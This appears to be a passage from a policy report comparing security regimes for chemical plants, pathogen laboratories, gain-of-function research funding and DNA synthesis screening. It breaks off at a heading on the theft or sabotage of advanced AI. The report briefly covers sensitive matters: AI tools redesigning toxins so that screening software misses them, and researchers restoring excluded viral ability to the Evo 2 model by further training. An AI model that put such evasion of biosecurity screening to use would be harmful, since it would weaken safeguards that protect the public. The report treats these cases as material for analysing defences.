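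The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards had all four elements on paper. Congress authorised them in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the rules the next year. The rules listed about 300 chemicals, and a site that held more than a set amount of any of them had to report it. The department then assessed what attackers could do by releasing, stealing or contaminating the chemicals. More than 40,000 sites reported, and the department eventually classed about 3,200 as high-risk. It sorted these into four tiers, with the most dangerous in Tier 1.

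Each high-risk site had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, including ones for perimeters, access, deliveries, theft, sabotage, cybersecurity, background checks, training, emergency response and record-keeping. The standards were stricter for Tier 1 sites than for Tier 4 sites. The department could not legally reject a plan for lacking a particular measure, such as a fence, so inspectors had to judge whether the plan as a whole was good enough. They visited the site before approving the plan and returned later to check that the site was following it. The department could fine a site that did not comply or order it to close.

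This flexibility required a lot of expert work, which the department was slow to do. In 2013, GAO estimated that reviewing the waiting plans could take another seven to nine years, though the department later sped up and cleared the backlog. The department published its guidance in 2009 and had not updated the cybersecurity advice by 2020, although attackers' methods had changed greatly. Even if a performance standard stays the same, companies and inspectors need current advice on how to meet it as technology changes.

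Congress had only ever authorised the programme for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on July 28. The government could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, follow their security plans, admit inspectors or submit employees' names for checks against its terrorist watchlist. The agency in charge said that more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap. It continued to offer companies free advice and voluntary site visits. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme. Some companies probably kept the fences and guards they had already paid for, but nobody can say how many because the mandatory inspections had stopped.

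Other industries have had trouble with different elements. Regulators can fine electric utilities more than $1 million a day for violating mandatory security standards, but the fines are usually far smaller, and a large utility can easily afford them. The federal office that protects health records has enough inspectors to visit only a small fraction of the hospitals, clinics and insurers it oversees, so it mostly investigates after a complaint or a breach. Payment card companies require many online shops to pass regular automated scans, but some approved scanners have passed websites with serious flaws, and using those scanners more often would only produce more false reassurance.

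Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell from public data which of these systems gives the best security. Companies and regulators keep many failures secret, and the industries face different attackers. Fines and completed audits measure how well companies follow the rules, and few industries besides nuclear regularly test whether a realistic attack would succeed. Mitch and colleagues therefore rely on informed judgment when they rate how much security each of their options for governing AI would achieve.

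## How are dangerous pathogens secured in laboratories?

Scientists need live pathogens to develop vaccines, test drugs and diagnose disease, so a government cannot seal every sample in a vault. At the end of 2024, 230 US universities, companies, public health laboratories and other organisations had permission to hold select agents. They use many of the same security measures as nuclear plants, such as barriers, alarms and staff checks, but pathogens, unlike nuclear material, can reproduce.

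### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biosafety means preventing accidents with pathogens, such as infecting a worker or letting a virus escape. Laboratory biosecurity means preventing people from stealing, misusing or deliberately releasing them. A locked door helps with both because it keeps out untrained visitors and thieves. The two can conflict, as when a sign naming the pathogen behind a door warns firefighters but also helps thieves find it.

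Laboratories contain pathogens at one of four biosafety levels. At level 4, the highest, scientists work in sealed rooms, either wearing suits with their own air supply or handling samples through gloves built into airtight cabinets. This protects very well against a spill but much less against a scientist who has permission to be there and decides to take a sample out, because the design relies on the people inside wanting to keep the pathogen in.

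An organism's biosafety level depends mainly on how badly it could harm workers and the public in an accident. Ranking organisms by how useful they would be to an attacker often gives a different order. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) gives examples of organisms in the World Health Organization's four risk groups, which correspond to the biosafety levels. The table compares the risk groups of some of these organisms with their current status under US security rules.

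| Organism | Risk group for biosafety | Status under US security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism bacterium | 2 | Tier 1 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 3 | Not a select agent |
| Anthrax bacterium | 3 | Tier 1 |
| Lassa fever virus | 4 | Select agent, but not Tier 1 |
| Ebola virus | 4 | Tier 1 |

In 2024, 119 US organisations were registered for Tier 1 agents, but only eight had a biosafety level 4 laboratory. Concentrating security on level 4 laboratories would miss the other 111 organisations. Forty-eight organisations had approval to work with Tier 1 agents at level 2, where containment is fairly basic.

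### From mail order to a national register

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection. He pretended that his home was a laboratory. The supplier shipped the vials, but its staff became suspicious when he phoned to complain about the delay, and they alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from acquiring the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

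Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to the first select agent list. The rules took effect in 1997 and covered only laboratories that shipped or received the agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had only kept an old stock in its freezer had never had to register. A 2002 law closed this gap by regulating possession as well as transfer. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture now jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program.

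### What a registered laboratory must do

eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* requires anyone in the United States to have a certificate of registration before possessing, using or transferring a select agent. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers one site and specific agents and activities. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample is exempt if it secures the sample, reports it and, in most cases, destroys or transfers it within seven days. Each registered organisation must appoint a "Responsible Official" who has the authority to enforce the rules and is physically present at the site.

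The organisation must assess its site's risks and write a security plan based on them, with stricter protection for more dangerous agents. The plan must cover physical security, inventories, computer systems, visitors, repairs, lost keys and suspicious behaviour. Freezers that hold select agents must be locked or otherwise secured, and a cleaner without approval who could reach an agent must have a continuous escort. A laboratory may replace these basic measures with others that are at least as secure, so the rules are partly prescriptive and partly performance-based.

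A laboratory decides for itself which threats are realistic, whereas a nuclear plant receives an official description of the attackers it must defeat. This flexibility makes sense for sites as different as a small veterinary laboratory and a military research institute. However, two laboratories with the same virus may prepare for very different attackers, and inspectors have no common standard for judging whether either plan is too weak.

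The computer security rules apply to all registered laboratories, not only those with Tier 1 agents. Systems that control doors or hold inventory records need regular updates and protection against malicious software. Laboratories must isolate outside connections to the systems that manage security or limit them to authorised users, and staff may see only the information their jobs require. Laboratories also need backup measures in case their cameras or electronic locks stop working.

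For each agent in long-term storage, the laboratory must record the strain, its source, how many containers it acquired, where it keeps them, and who moves them in and out. It must audit the complete inventory when a collection moves, when the scientist in charge arrives or leaves, or after a theft or loss. Sending an agent to another laboratory requires federal approval in advance, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and immediately report a package more than 48 hours late.

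Federal inspectors may arrive without warning. They made 196 inspections in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and usually fully review each site about every three years, when its registration comes up for renewal. The program aims to send the laboratory its final inspection report within 30 business days.

If a laboratory breaks the rules, the programme can put it on a voluntary correction plan, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to investigators who can seek fines. The 2002 law allows fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Possessing a pathogen without a peaceful purpose is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred one organisation for a possible fine over its inventory and records.

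The programme concludes from the small number of problems that most laboratories comply with the rules, but it has less evidence on whether they could stop a thief. Each laboratory must test its security plan at least once a year with a drill or exercise that it designs and documents itself. The rules don't require anything like the mock attacks that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run at nuclear plants.

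### Extra protection for Tier 1 agents

Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess and monitor their staff and meet stricter physical security requirements. They must have at least three barriers against intruders, one of them monitored in all conditions, and the last must admit only approved people. Alarms must cover the laboratory whenever it is empty, and whoever monitors them must be able to judge whether an alarm is real and call for help. Entry outside working hours requires specific permission. The laboratory also needs a plan to keep its electronic locks secure during a power cut.

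The rule on response lets laboratories either establish that guards or police will reach the first barrier within 15 minutes of an alarm or install barriers strong enough to delay an intruder until help arrives. Only the second option directly compares the time an intruder needs with the time help takes to arrive. Suppose that, after the alarm, an intruder needs six minutes to get through the remaining barriers, take a vial and leave, and the police arrive after 12. The laboratory would meet the 15-minute limit even though the intruder had escaped with the vial. An inspector could still object because the laboratory's security plan must be "sufficient" to prevent theft, but would have to rely on that general wording.

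Smallpox has its own rules, which are much closer to those for a nuclear site. Staff who can access the virus unaccompanied need a Top Secret clearance. The site must have four barriers, including a perimeter fence. Trained guards must be on duty at all times and able to stop the attackers identified in the site's risk assessment. Samples must be stored in containers that reveal tampering.

All these rules apply to the organisms themselves, and other useful items, such as equipment, can leave a laboratory more easily. In its October 2026 report *Public Health Preparedness*, the US Government Accountability Office called for action on the biosecurity risks that arise when federal agencies dispose of surplus laboratory equipment, which they can donate or sell.

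### Thefts, losses and releases

In 2024, the latest year with annual figures, there were no reported thefts, nine reported losses and 273 reported releases. A theft is the unauthorised taking of an agent. A loss is a failure to account for an agent, whatever the reason. A release occurs when a worker is exposed to an agent or the agent escapes its primary containment barriers. Releases include needlestick injuries, bites from infected animals and spills outside a safety cabinet.

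Releases therefore mostly reflect biosafety, and they are a poor measure even of how safe registered laboratories are, because laboratories outside the programme reported 190 of the 273 releases. Those laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards. Many of these laboratories test patient samples and may not know that they are handling a select agent until the result comes back. None of the 273 releases caused an illness.

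In one of the nine losses, the laboratory later found the missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping. Typically, someone had used or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory. An earlier review, which Morse summarises, found that laboratories reported 88 losses and no thefts from 2004 to 2010. Investigators confirmed only one of those losses, a fungus sample that disappeared in one of 3,412 shipments. The FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the sample.

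The absence of reported thefts is encouraging, but laboratories can only report thefts they notice. If ten thefts had occurred and each had a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of no reports would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of discovery. It could be very low for a small sample taken from a larger stock. For example, the flask that investigators linked to the anthrax letters was still in the laboratory after the attacks.

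### Why nuclear methods fit badly

The IAEA's nuclear categories and a nuclear plant's stock accounting both depend on how much material there is. Quantity matters much less for pathogens, because a thief can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. In ideal conditions, a bacterium that divided once an hour would have nearly 17 million descendants after a day. It would therefore make little sense to protect a laboratory with ten vials of anthrax more strictly than a laboratory with one.

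US rules reflect this difference in their treatment of toxins, which are poisons that organisms produce and cannot multiply. Small amounts of a toxin are exempt from most of the rules, with limits ranging from 1 milligram for botulinum toxin to 10,000 milligrams for two fungal toxins. The rules set no exempt quantity for live agents. Laboratories must also track toxins by weight or volume and live agents by container.

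Counting containers cannot show whether someone has removed a little of the contents or grown an extra vial without recording it. The inventory rule also covers only long-term storage, so laboratories need not list every culture growing in an incubator. A stricter rule would not help much, since the quantity in a culture changes by the hour and scientists routinely divide, use up and destroy their samples.

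Stocks can also disappear from the records. In 2014, government scientists clearing a cold-storage room in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus that had apparently been there since around the 1950s. Nobody had known the vials existed, so an audit of the official inventory would not have revealed a theft.

Many pathogens live in soil, animals or sick people, whereas highly enriched uranium has to come from an industrial plant. US laboratories reported finding select agents in diagnostic and environmental samples 1,484 times in 2024, including 214 findings of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a disease people can catch from rabbits and ticks. US law doesn't regulate a select agent in its natural environment until someone extracts or cultivates it. Morse agrees with critics that laboratory security has limited benefit when a person with some microbiological training could find the organism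 elsewhere, and that it may create a false sense of security.

The strength of this objection depends on the organism. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so guarding the known stocks closes off one of very few ways to get it. DNA synthesis may be another, and laboratory guards cannot prevent that. Even where a species is common, a laboratory strain may be more valuable to an attacker than a wild one because scientists have already identified it and established how dangerous it is. Securing that strain makes an attack harder but not impossible.

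### Matching protection to risk

Biosecurity specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, including Jennifer Gaudioso and Reynolds Salerno, proposed that each laboratory start by assessing how hard each of its organisms would be to obtain elsewhere, grow and spread, and how much harm it could do. The laboratory would then consider who might want the organism and how they might take it, and rank these scenarios by likelihood and consequences. Managers would decide which scenarios to guard against and which to accept. The specialists argued against simply copying the protection that Sandia had spent decades designing for nuclear weapons.

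Biosecurity specialists think most pathogens need little security beyond good laboratory practice, such as locked freezers, accurate records and staff known to their managers, though a few need much more. They put more weight on staff, record-keeping, transport and information than on fences and guards, because the most likely thief is someone who already works with the organism.

Laboratory security is more useful for pathogens that are hard to get elsewhere. To use invented numbers, if every laboratory had perfect security, this might stop 95% of attempts to get a virus that exists nowhere else, but only 10% of attempts to get a common soil bacterium, because most people who failed at a laboratory would find it outdoors. The same alarm system would then prevent almost ten times as many attempts if it protected the virus, so spending equally on both would waste much of the money.

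The 2005 US rules applied the same controls to every select agent, although the agents differed greatly in how dangerous they were and how easily someone could use them as a weapon. In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk. President Obama ordered the change the following year, and a federal panel chose the original 13 Tier 1 agents using several criteria, including information from intelligence agencies.

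The government still adjusts the list. Changes that took effect in January 2025 removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that usually infect livestock, and moved Nipah virus, which can kill people, into Tier 1. The *Brucella* species had been among the agents most often registered with the CDC, so the number of registered laboratories may fall even if none close.

Risk-based protection depends on ranking agents accurately, and an attacker's intentions are the hardest part to estimate. If thieves know that Tier 1 agents have the best protection, some may try to steal an agent ranked just below them, like the attacker in Brown and Cox's example who switches to the undefended plan. The US system limits this problem by requiring basic security for every select agent, but it cannot do the same for dangerous organisms that are not on the list.

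### The cost to science

Many scientists feared that the laws of 2001 and 2002 would drive people away from the research needed to defend against an attack. Dias and colleagues tested this in 2010 by analysing papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, using papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not cover, as a comparison. They left out papers that the rules could not have affected, such as reviews, and used two databases of federal grants to calculate the number of papers published per million dollars. Morse reports their results, from which the change in cost per paper can be calculated.

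| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, which suggests that part of the increase for anthrax and Ebola was unrelated to security. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Both agents are under the same rules, so the laws alone probably don't explain such different increases.

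Funding probably explains part of the gap. The government put far more money into research on these diseases after the 2001 attacks, and papers appear years after the grants that pay for them. If funding quadrupled overnight and the extra papers took three years to arrive, the number of papers per dollar would temporarily fall by three-quarters even without a new law. Morse adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising cost of animals and of high-containment animal experiments. *Klebsiella* is a weak comparison in this respect because scientists can study it in an ordinary laboratory. The evidence therefore does not fully support the headline of The Scientist's article about the study, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

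Other results were more favourable. The total number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, although many soon left. Some of those who left may have been students who changed subject after their degrees. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In phone interviews, scientists said they were still working with partners elsewhere, but that sending samples, particularly abroad, had become slower and involved more paperwork.

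Surveys support the complaints about time and money. In 2004 and 2005, Sandia found that about 40% of select agent researchers had spent research funds on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Some laboratories also reportedly destroyed microbe collections to avoid registering, which could have eliminated irreplaceable strains. Morse found no good data on how many did so, or how many collections would have disappeared anyway for lack of money. Morse had some stake in the answer, as a CDC scientist who co-chaired the committee behind the original rules.

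Between 2015 and 2024, the number of registered organisations fell from 291 to 230, and approved transfers fell from 463 to 231. Scientists might see this as research lost to bureaucracy, while security officers might welcome having fewer pathogen stores to protect. The three organisations that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Registration can take years. The programme approved one application in 2024 that it had received in 2019, though applicants can also cause delays.

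### How other countries do it

Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack, and did not pass a new biosecurity law. According to Morse, it treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease and relied on its safety laws. One of these, dating from 1900, required scientists working with dangerous pathogens to have certain qualifications and a state licence. Such a system lets the government know who has the organisms and whether they are competent, but it is less suited to catching a competent scientist with bad intentions.

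The United Kingdom added security powers to its existing safety rules through the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which requires anyone who keeps a listed pathogen or toxin to notify the Home Office. Police can ask how the site protects the material and who has access to it, inspect the premises and order specific improvements. The home secretary can bar a named person from access or order the laboratory to dispose of the material. The United Kingdom therefore relies more than the United States on officials' judgment of each site and person. A separate agency, the Health and Safety Executive, enforces biosafety.

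Canada combines safety and security in one law, the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009, which came fully into force in December 2015. It generally requires a licence for work with any human pathogen in risk groups 2 to 4, including common causes of food poisoning that the American programme does not cover. For a shorter list of "security sensitive" agents, staff must have a government security clearance or be supervised by someone who does. Canada's regulator therefore knows about, and must oversee, many more laboratories than its American counterpart.

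The World Health Organization (WHO) first included biosecurity in its laboratory safety manual in 2004, then published separate guidance in 2006 and revised it in 2024. The guidance recommends that laboratories assess their own risks and choose measures to match, much as the Sandia specialists proposed. This suits countries that cannot afford American levels of equipment, but the guidance is not binding. Smallpox is unusual because WHO teams regularly inspect the only two laboratories with international permission to keep the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia.

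Governance also varies among countries with level 4 laboratories, which have the strictest safety requirements. In 2021, the biosecurity researchers Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz counted 59 of these laboratories in 23 countries, including some planned or under construction. Only about a quarter of those countries scored highly for biosafety and biosecurity on the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' preparedness for epidemics. The index relies on public information, so a country could score well for a law it barely enforces, or badly because it keeps its security arrangements secret.

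## How are dangerous biological information and services protected?

In 2002, scientists in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus without starting from a sample of the virus. They used its published genetic sequence and DNA that a company made to order, so locking up existing samples would not have stopped them.

A computer can store and copy a genetic sequence like any other text. Specialist companies make DNA from these sequences for ordinary laboratories, and benchtop machines let laboratories make it themselves. Building a pathogen this way still takes skill and equipment, and some organisms are much harder to build than others. But where it is possible, guarding the physical samples isn't enough. Governments have started to control which experiments they fund and who can buy DNA, and researchers have proposed limits on who can see certain data.

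### Which experiments the US government will pay for

Dual-use research, such as a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine, has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone do harm. In May 2024 the US government issued a policy that sorted such research into two categories. Universities and funding agencies would review the first, dual-use research of concern. The second, work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, would also need review by a government department.

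The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen harmful new properties. The NIH ended its support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis.

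The replacement came on July 20, 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets these funding rules:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could turn into it | Allowed after an independent board reviews it |
| Research in a "country of concern", or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
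| Other risky research in countries with weak oversight | Allowed after the funding agency assesses the threat and the institution |

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it could seriously harm society and is either meant to produce one of seven results or has a substantial risk of doing so. The results include making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread, or harder to treat or detect; changing which species it infects; and re-creating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life.

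Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, whereas this one covers any pathogen, including those nobody thought to list, depending on what the experiment might produce. But a list is easier to apply. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test treatments, which changes the virus's host range. Whether the government can fund this work depends on whether the adapted virus could seriously harm society, and two competent biologists might disagree about that.

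Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The tuberculosis projects lend these complaints some support, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

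### Who must comply

The July policy applies to federal agencies, researchers who receive or apply for federal life sciences money, and the institutions that receive it. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposed project falls under the policy, and an official at their institution must certify the application. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say a project is not covered. If a funded project unexpectedly comes under the policy, the researcher must stop work and notify the agency within 24 hours. After a violation, both the researcher and the institution can lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years.

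The policy restricts privately funded work much less. If a foundation pays for a risky experiment at a university that also has federal grants, the university must look for such projects and report them to its main federal funder every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. A company with no federal money has no duties under the policy, though ignoring the recommended precautions may make it harder to get federal grants or contracts later. Banning the research outright would require a new law, and a group of officials is to look into one. The select agent rules apply regardless of who funds the work.

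The ban also exempts work done purely on computers, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A federally funded team may design a new pathogen in software, and the policy applies once the team proposes to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology instead of withholding money. The exemption spares a great deal of harmless modelling, but it also means that a dangerous design could exist as an easily copied file before anyone has to review it.

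NIH told scientists in a July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that suspended projects would stay paused until the agency issued its own instructions. The policy gives agencies 120 days to do this in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

A DNA supplier's software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee checks what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it, such as a job in a vaccine laboratory. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives. Most flagged customers are also honest, because few customers intend harm.

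Gene synthesis suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. Several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government published its first screening guidance, also voluntary, in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Under a 2024 framework, federally funded scientists were to buy only from suppliers that screened.

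The May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking the White House whether a new one existed. The new framework was released on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, describes the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

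| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of DNA that suppliers check | 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), with a change due in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Its own statement | Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on who buys them | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
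| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Replacing suppliers' own statements with tests is probably the most important change. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that letting suppliers vouch for themselves left dangerous gaps. Oversight of the Y-12 uranium plant had the same weakness before the break-in.

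NIST's testing and other duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that the agency would get enough funding to do so much work so quickly, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gronvall pointed out that the rules apply only to newly made benchtop machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace the many older machines already in laboratories.

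### What is binding, and where

As of December 2026, the new US policy is still being phased in, with the last stage due in October 2027. It will require people and organisations that receive federal life sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers. Private companies and individuals without this funding can still buy from anyone. A supplier that sells only to them has no duty to screen and, as NTI observes, little reason to pay for screening when its competitors don't.

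Large suppliers have therefore asked for a law that covers everyone. In June 2026, some of their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House has a similar bill. A law would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which a later president could revise.

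The European Commission has included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel efforts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand and suggests that American purchasing rules could spread screening faster than a treaty would. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities will have to qualify, and may find it simplest to screen all its customers. But a supplier that doesn't want to sell to them can ignore the American rules, and an attacker would look for such a supplier.

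### How well screening works

Published tests have found serious gaps in how DNA suppliers screen orders. In one test, described in 2024 by Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were legal to sell and harmless on their own, but most of the companies had evidently not recognised what they were selling.

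Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs often failed to recognise them. The researchers told the programs' makers before publishing the study, so the makers were able to fix most of the problem before it came out. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team never made the toxins, so it could only estimate which would have been dangerous.

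Each supplier also sees only its own orders. Esvelt welcomed the November policy but warned that a customer could still divide purchases among several companies. To detect this, suppliers would have to compare orders with one another, which commercial customers may resist because their orders reveal what they are working on.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to remain unsure which suppliers are lax.

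Attackers are easier to catch if they don't know which suppliers screen poorly. Suppose 10 of 100 suppliers would miss a dangerous order. An attacker who knew which ones would order from one of them and avoid the other 90 companies' screening. If the attacker had to guess, about eight suppliers, on average, would flag the order before the attacker found one of the ten. If each reported it, the police would have about eight chances to investigate. This is a good reason for NIST not to publish each company's results, just as the NRC does not publish the number of attackers a reactor must withstand. The drawback is that honest customers can't tell which suppliers are careful either.

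### The dispute over openness

Biologists normally publish their data and methods so that others can check and build on them. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, and Moderna used it to design a vaccine within days, without waiting for a sample of the virus. If the sequence had been secret, the vaccine would have come later. Secrecy would also do the most harm to scientists outside a few rich institutions, some of whom work where outbreaks begin.

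The argument for secrecy is that a genetic sequence can sometimes replace a physical sample for an attacker, as it can for a vaccine company, so the attacker doesn't need to get past a laboratory's guards. Publication is also permanent. An agency can release a withheld result later, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. AI developers have the same difficulty with their algorithmic insights.

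In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that two journals leave out details of experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both. One practical problem in the dispute was that officials had found no workable way to give the full details only to the scientists who needed them, which left few options between publishing everything and withholding the details from everyone.

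The July 2026 policy only partly addresses the publication of dangerous biological information. Projects that go to the review board need a plan for limiting risks, which can include warning a journal before submitting a paper. The policy also counts the spread of dangerous information as a possible harm to society. But it only suggests that journals consider stricter review, and it has no power over what a privately funded scientist posts online. By the time a paper reaches an editor, the experiment is finished and several people know the result. A review before the work begins therefore has a better chance of keeping the result secret.

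### Grading biological data

Several researchers have proposed restricting only some biological data. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount of data that could help an AI model learn what makes a virus more dangerous. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 Harvard report on biological threats by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, also treats data separately from AI tools and DNA orders.

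This is a graded approach, like the IAEA's categories for nuclear material, but biological data are harder to grade because their risks don't simply add up as quantities of uranium do. Two datasets that look harmless may become dangerous when someone combines them. A dataset's risk can also rise after publication, as AI models get better at extracting information from it.

Some AI developers already leave certain biological data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from across the living world, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the model further on viral data, which was possible because both the data and the model weights were public. Excluding data is therefore a weak safeguard for an openly released model if anyone can download the data. Restricting access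 should work better for unpublished measurements.

How people get access matters as much as who gets it. If 200 approved laboratories each downloaded a restricted dataset, and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the data stayed on one well-guarded computer with the same annual risk, and the laboratories sent their analyses to it, the chance of a leak would be only 1%. These figures are invented, and real leaks may not be independent, but the example suggests that running analyses where the data is stored is safer than sending out copies. This arrangement is less convenient for scientists. An approval that takes two months might be tolerable for a long project but useless during an outbreak, so any such system would need a fast route for emergencies.

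### Laboratory networks and remote laboratories

Restricting access to data protects them only if the computers that hold them are secure. The computer security rules for select agent laboratories don't apply to a laboratory that has dangerous data but no select agents. The July 2026 policy lists "stringent cybersecurity practices" as one safeguard for risky projects, and the review board must include experts in the field. The policy does not specify which practices count as stringent or require anyone to test them with a mock attack.

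Besides stealing information, an intruder on a laboratory's network could corrupt results, change an inventory or interfere with the equipment that keeps samples contained. Backups help restore altered records if someone notices the change, but they can't repair an experiment that has already gone wrong.

Benchtop DNA machines are harder to secure because their safeguards are partly software and the customer owns the machine. *Manufacturers* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the old framework, lists cybersecurity among six steps for companies that make them. The new policy's requirement that a verified screener approve each job is stronger, but an owner has unlimited time to look for a way around it. Constant connection to an outside service also gives hackers a new way in and may expose confidential designs. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions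 that NIST must verify, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how strict those conditions are.

In a "cloud" laboratory, robots carry out experiments that customers send over the internet. This can remove some practical obstacles for an unskilled attacker, who doesn't need to own the equipment or know how to use it. But the company running the laboratory can also check who customers are, refuse jobs and keep records, and these safeguards are missing when someone works alone in a private space.

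Screening experiments is harder than screening DNA. A DNA supplier can compare a sequence with a list of dangerous ones, but the individual steps of a harmful experiment may look the same as those of routine vaccine work, and a customer could split a project between two laboratories. Checking the customer is therefore likely to matter more than checking the instructions. The two US policies of 2026 do not require a cloud laboratory to check either if it takes no federal life sciences money.

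## How could an advanced AI system be stolen or sabotaged?

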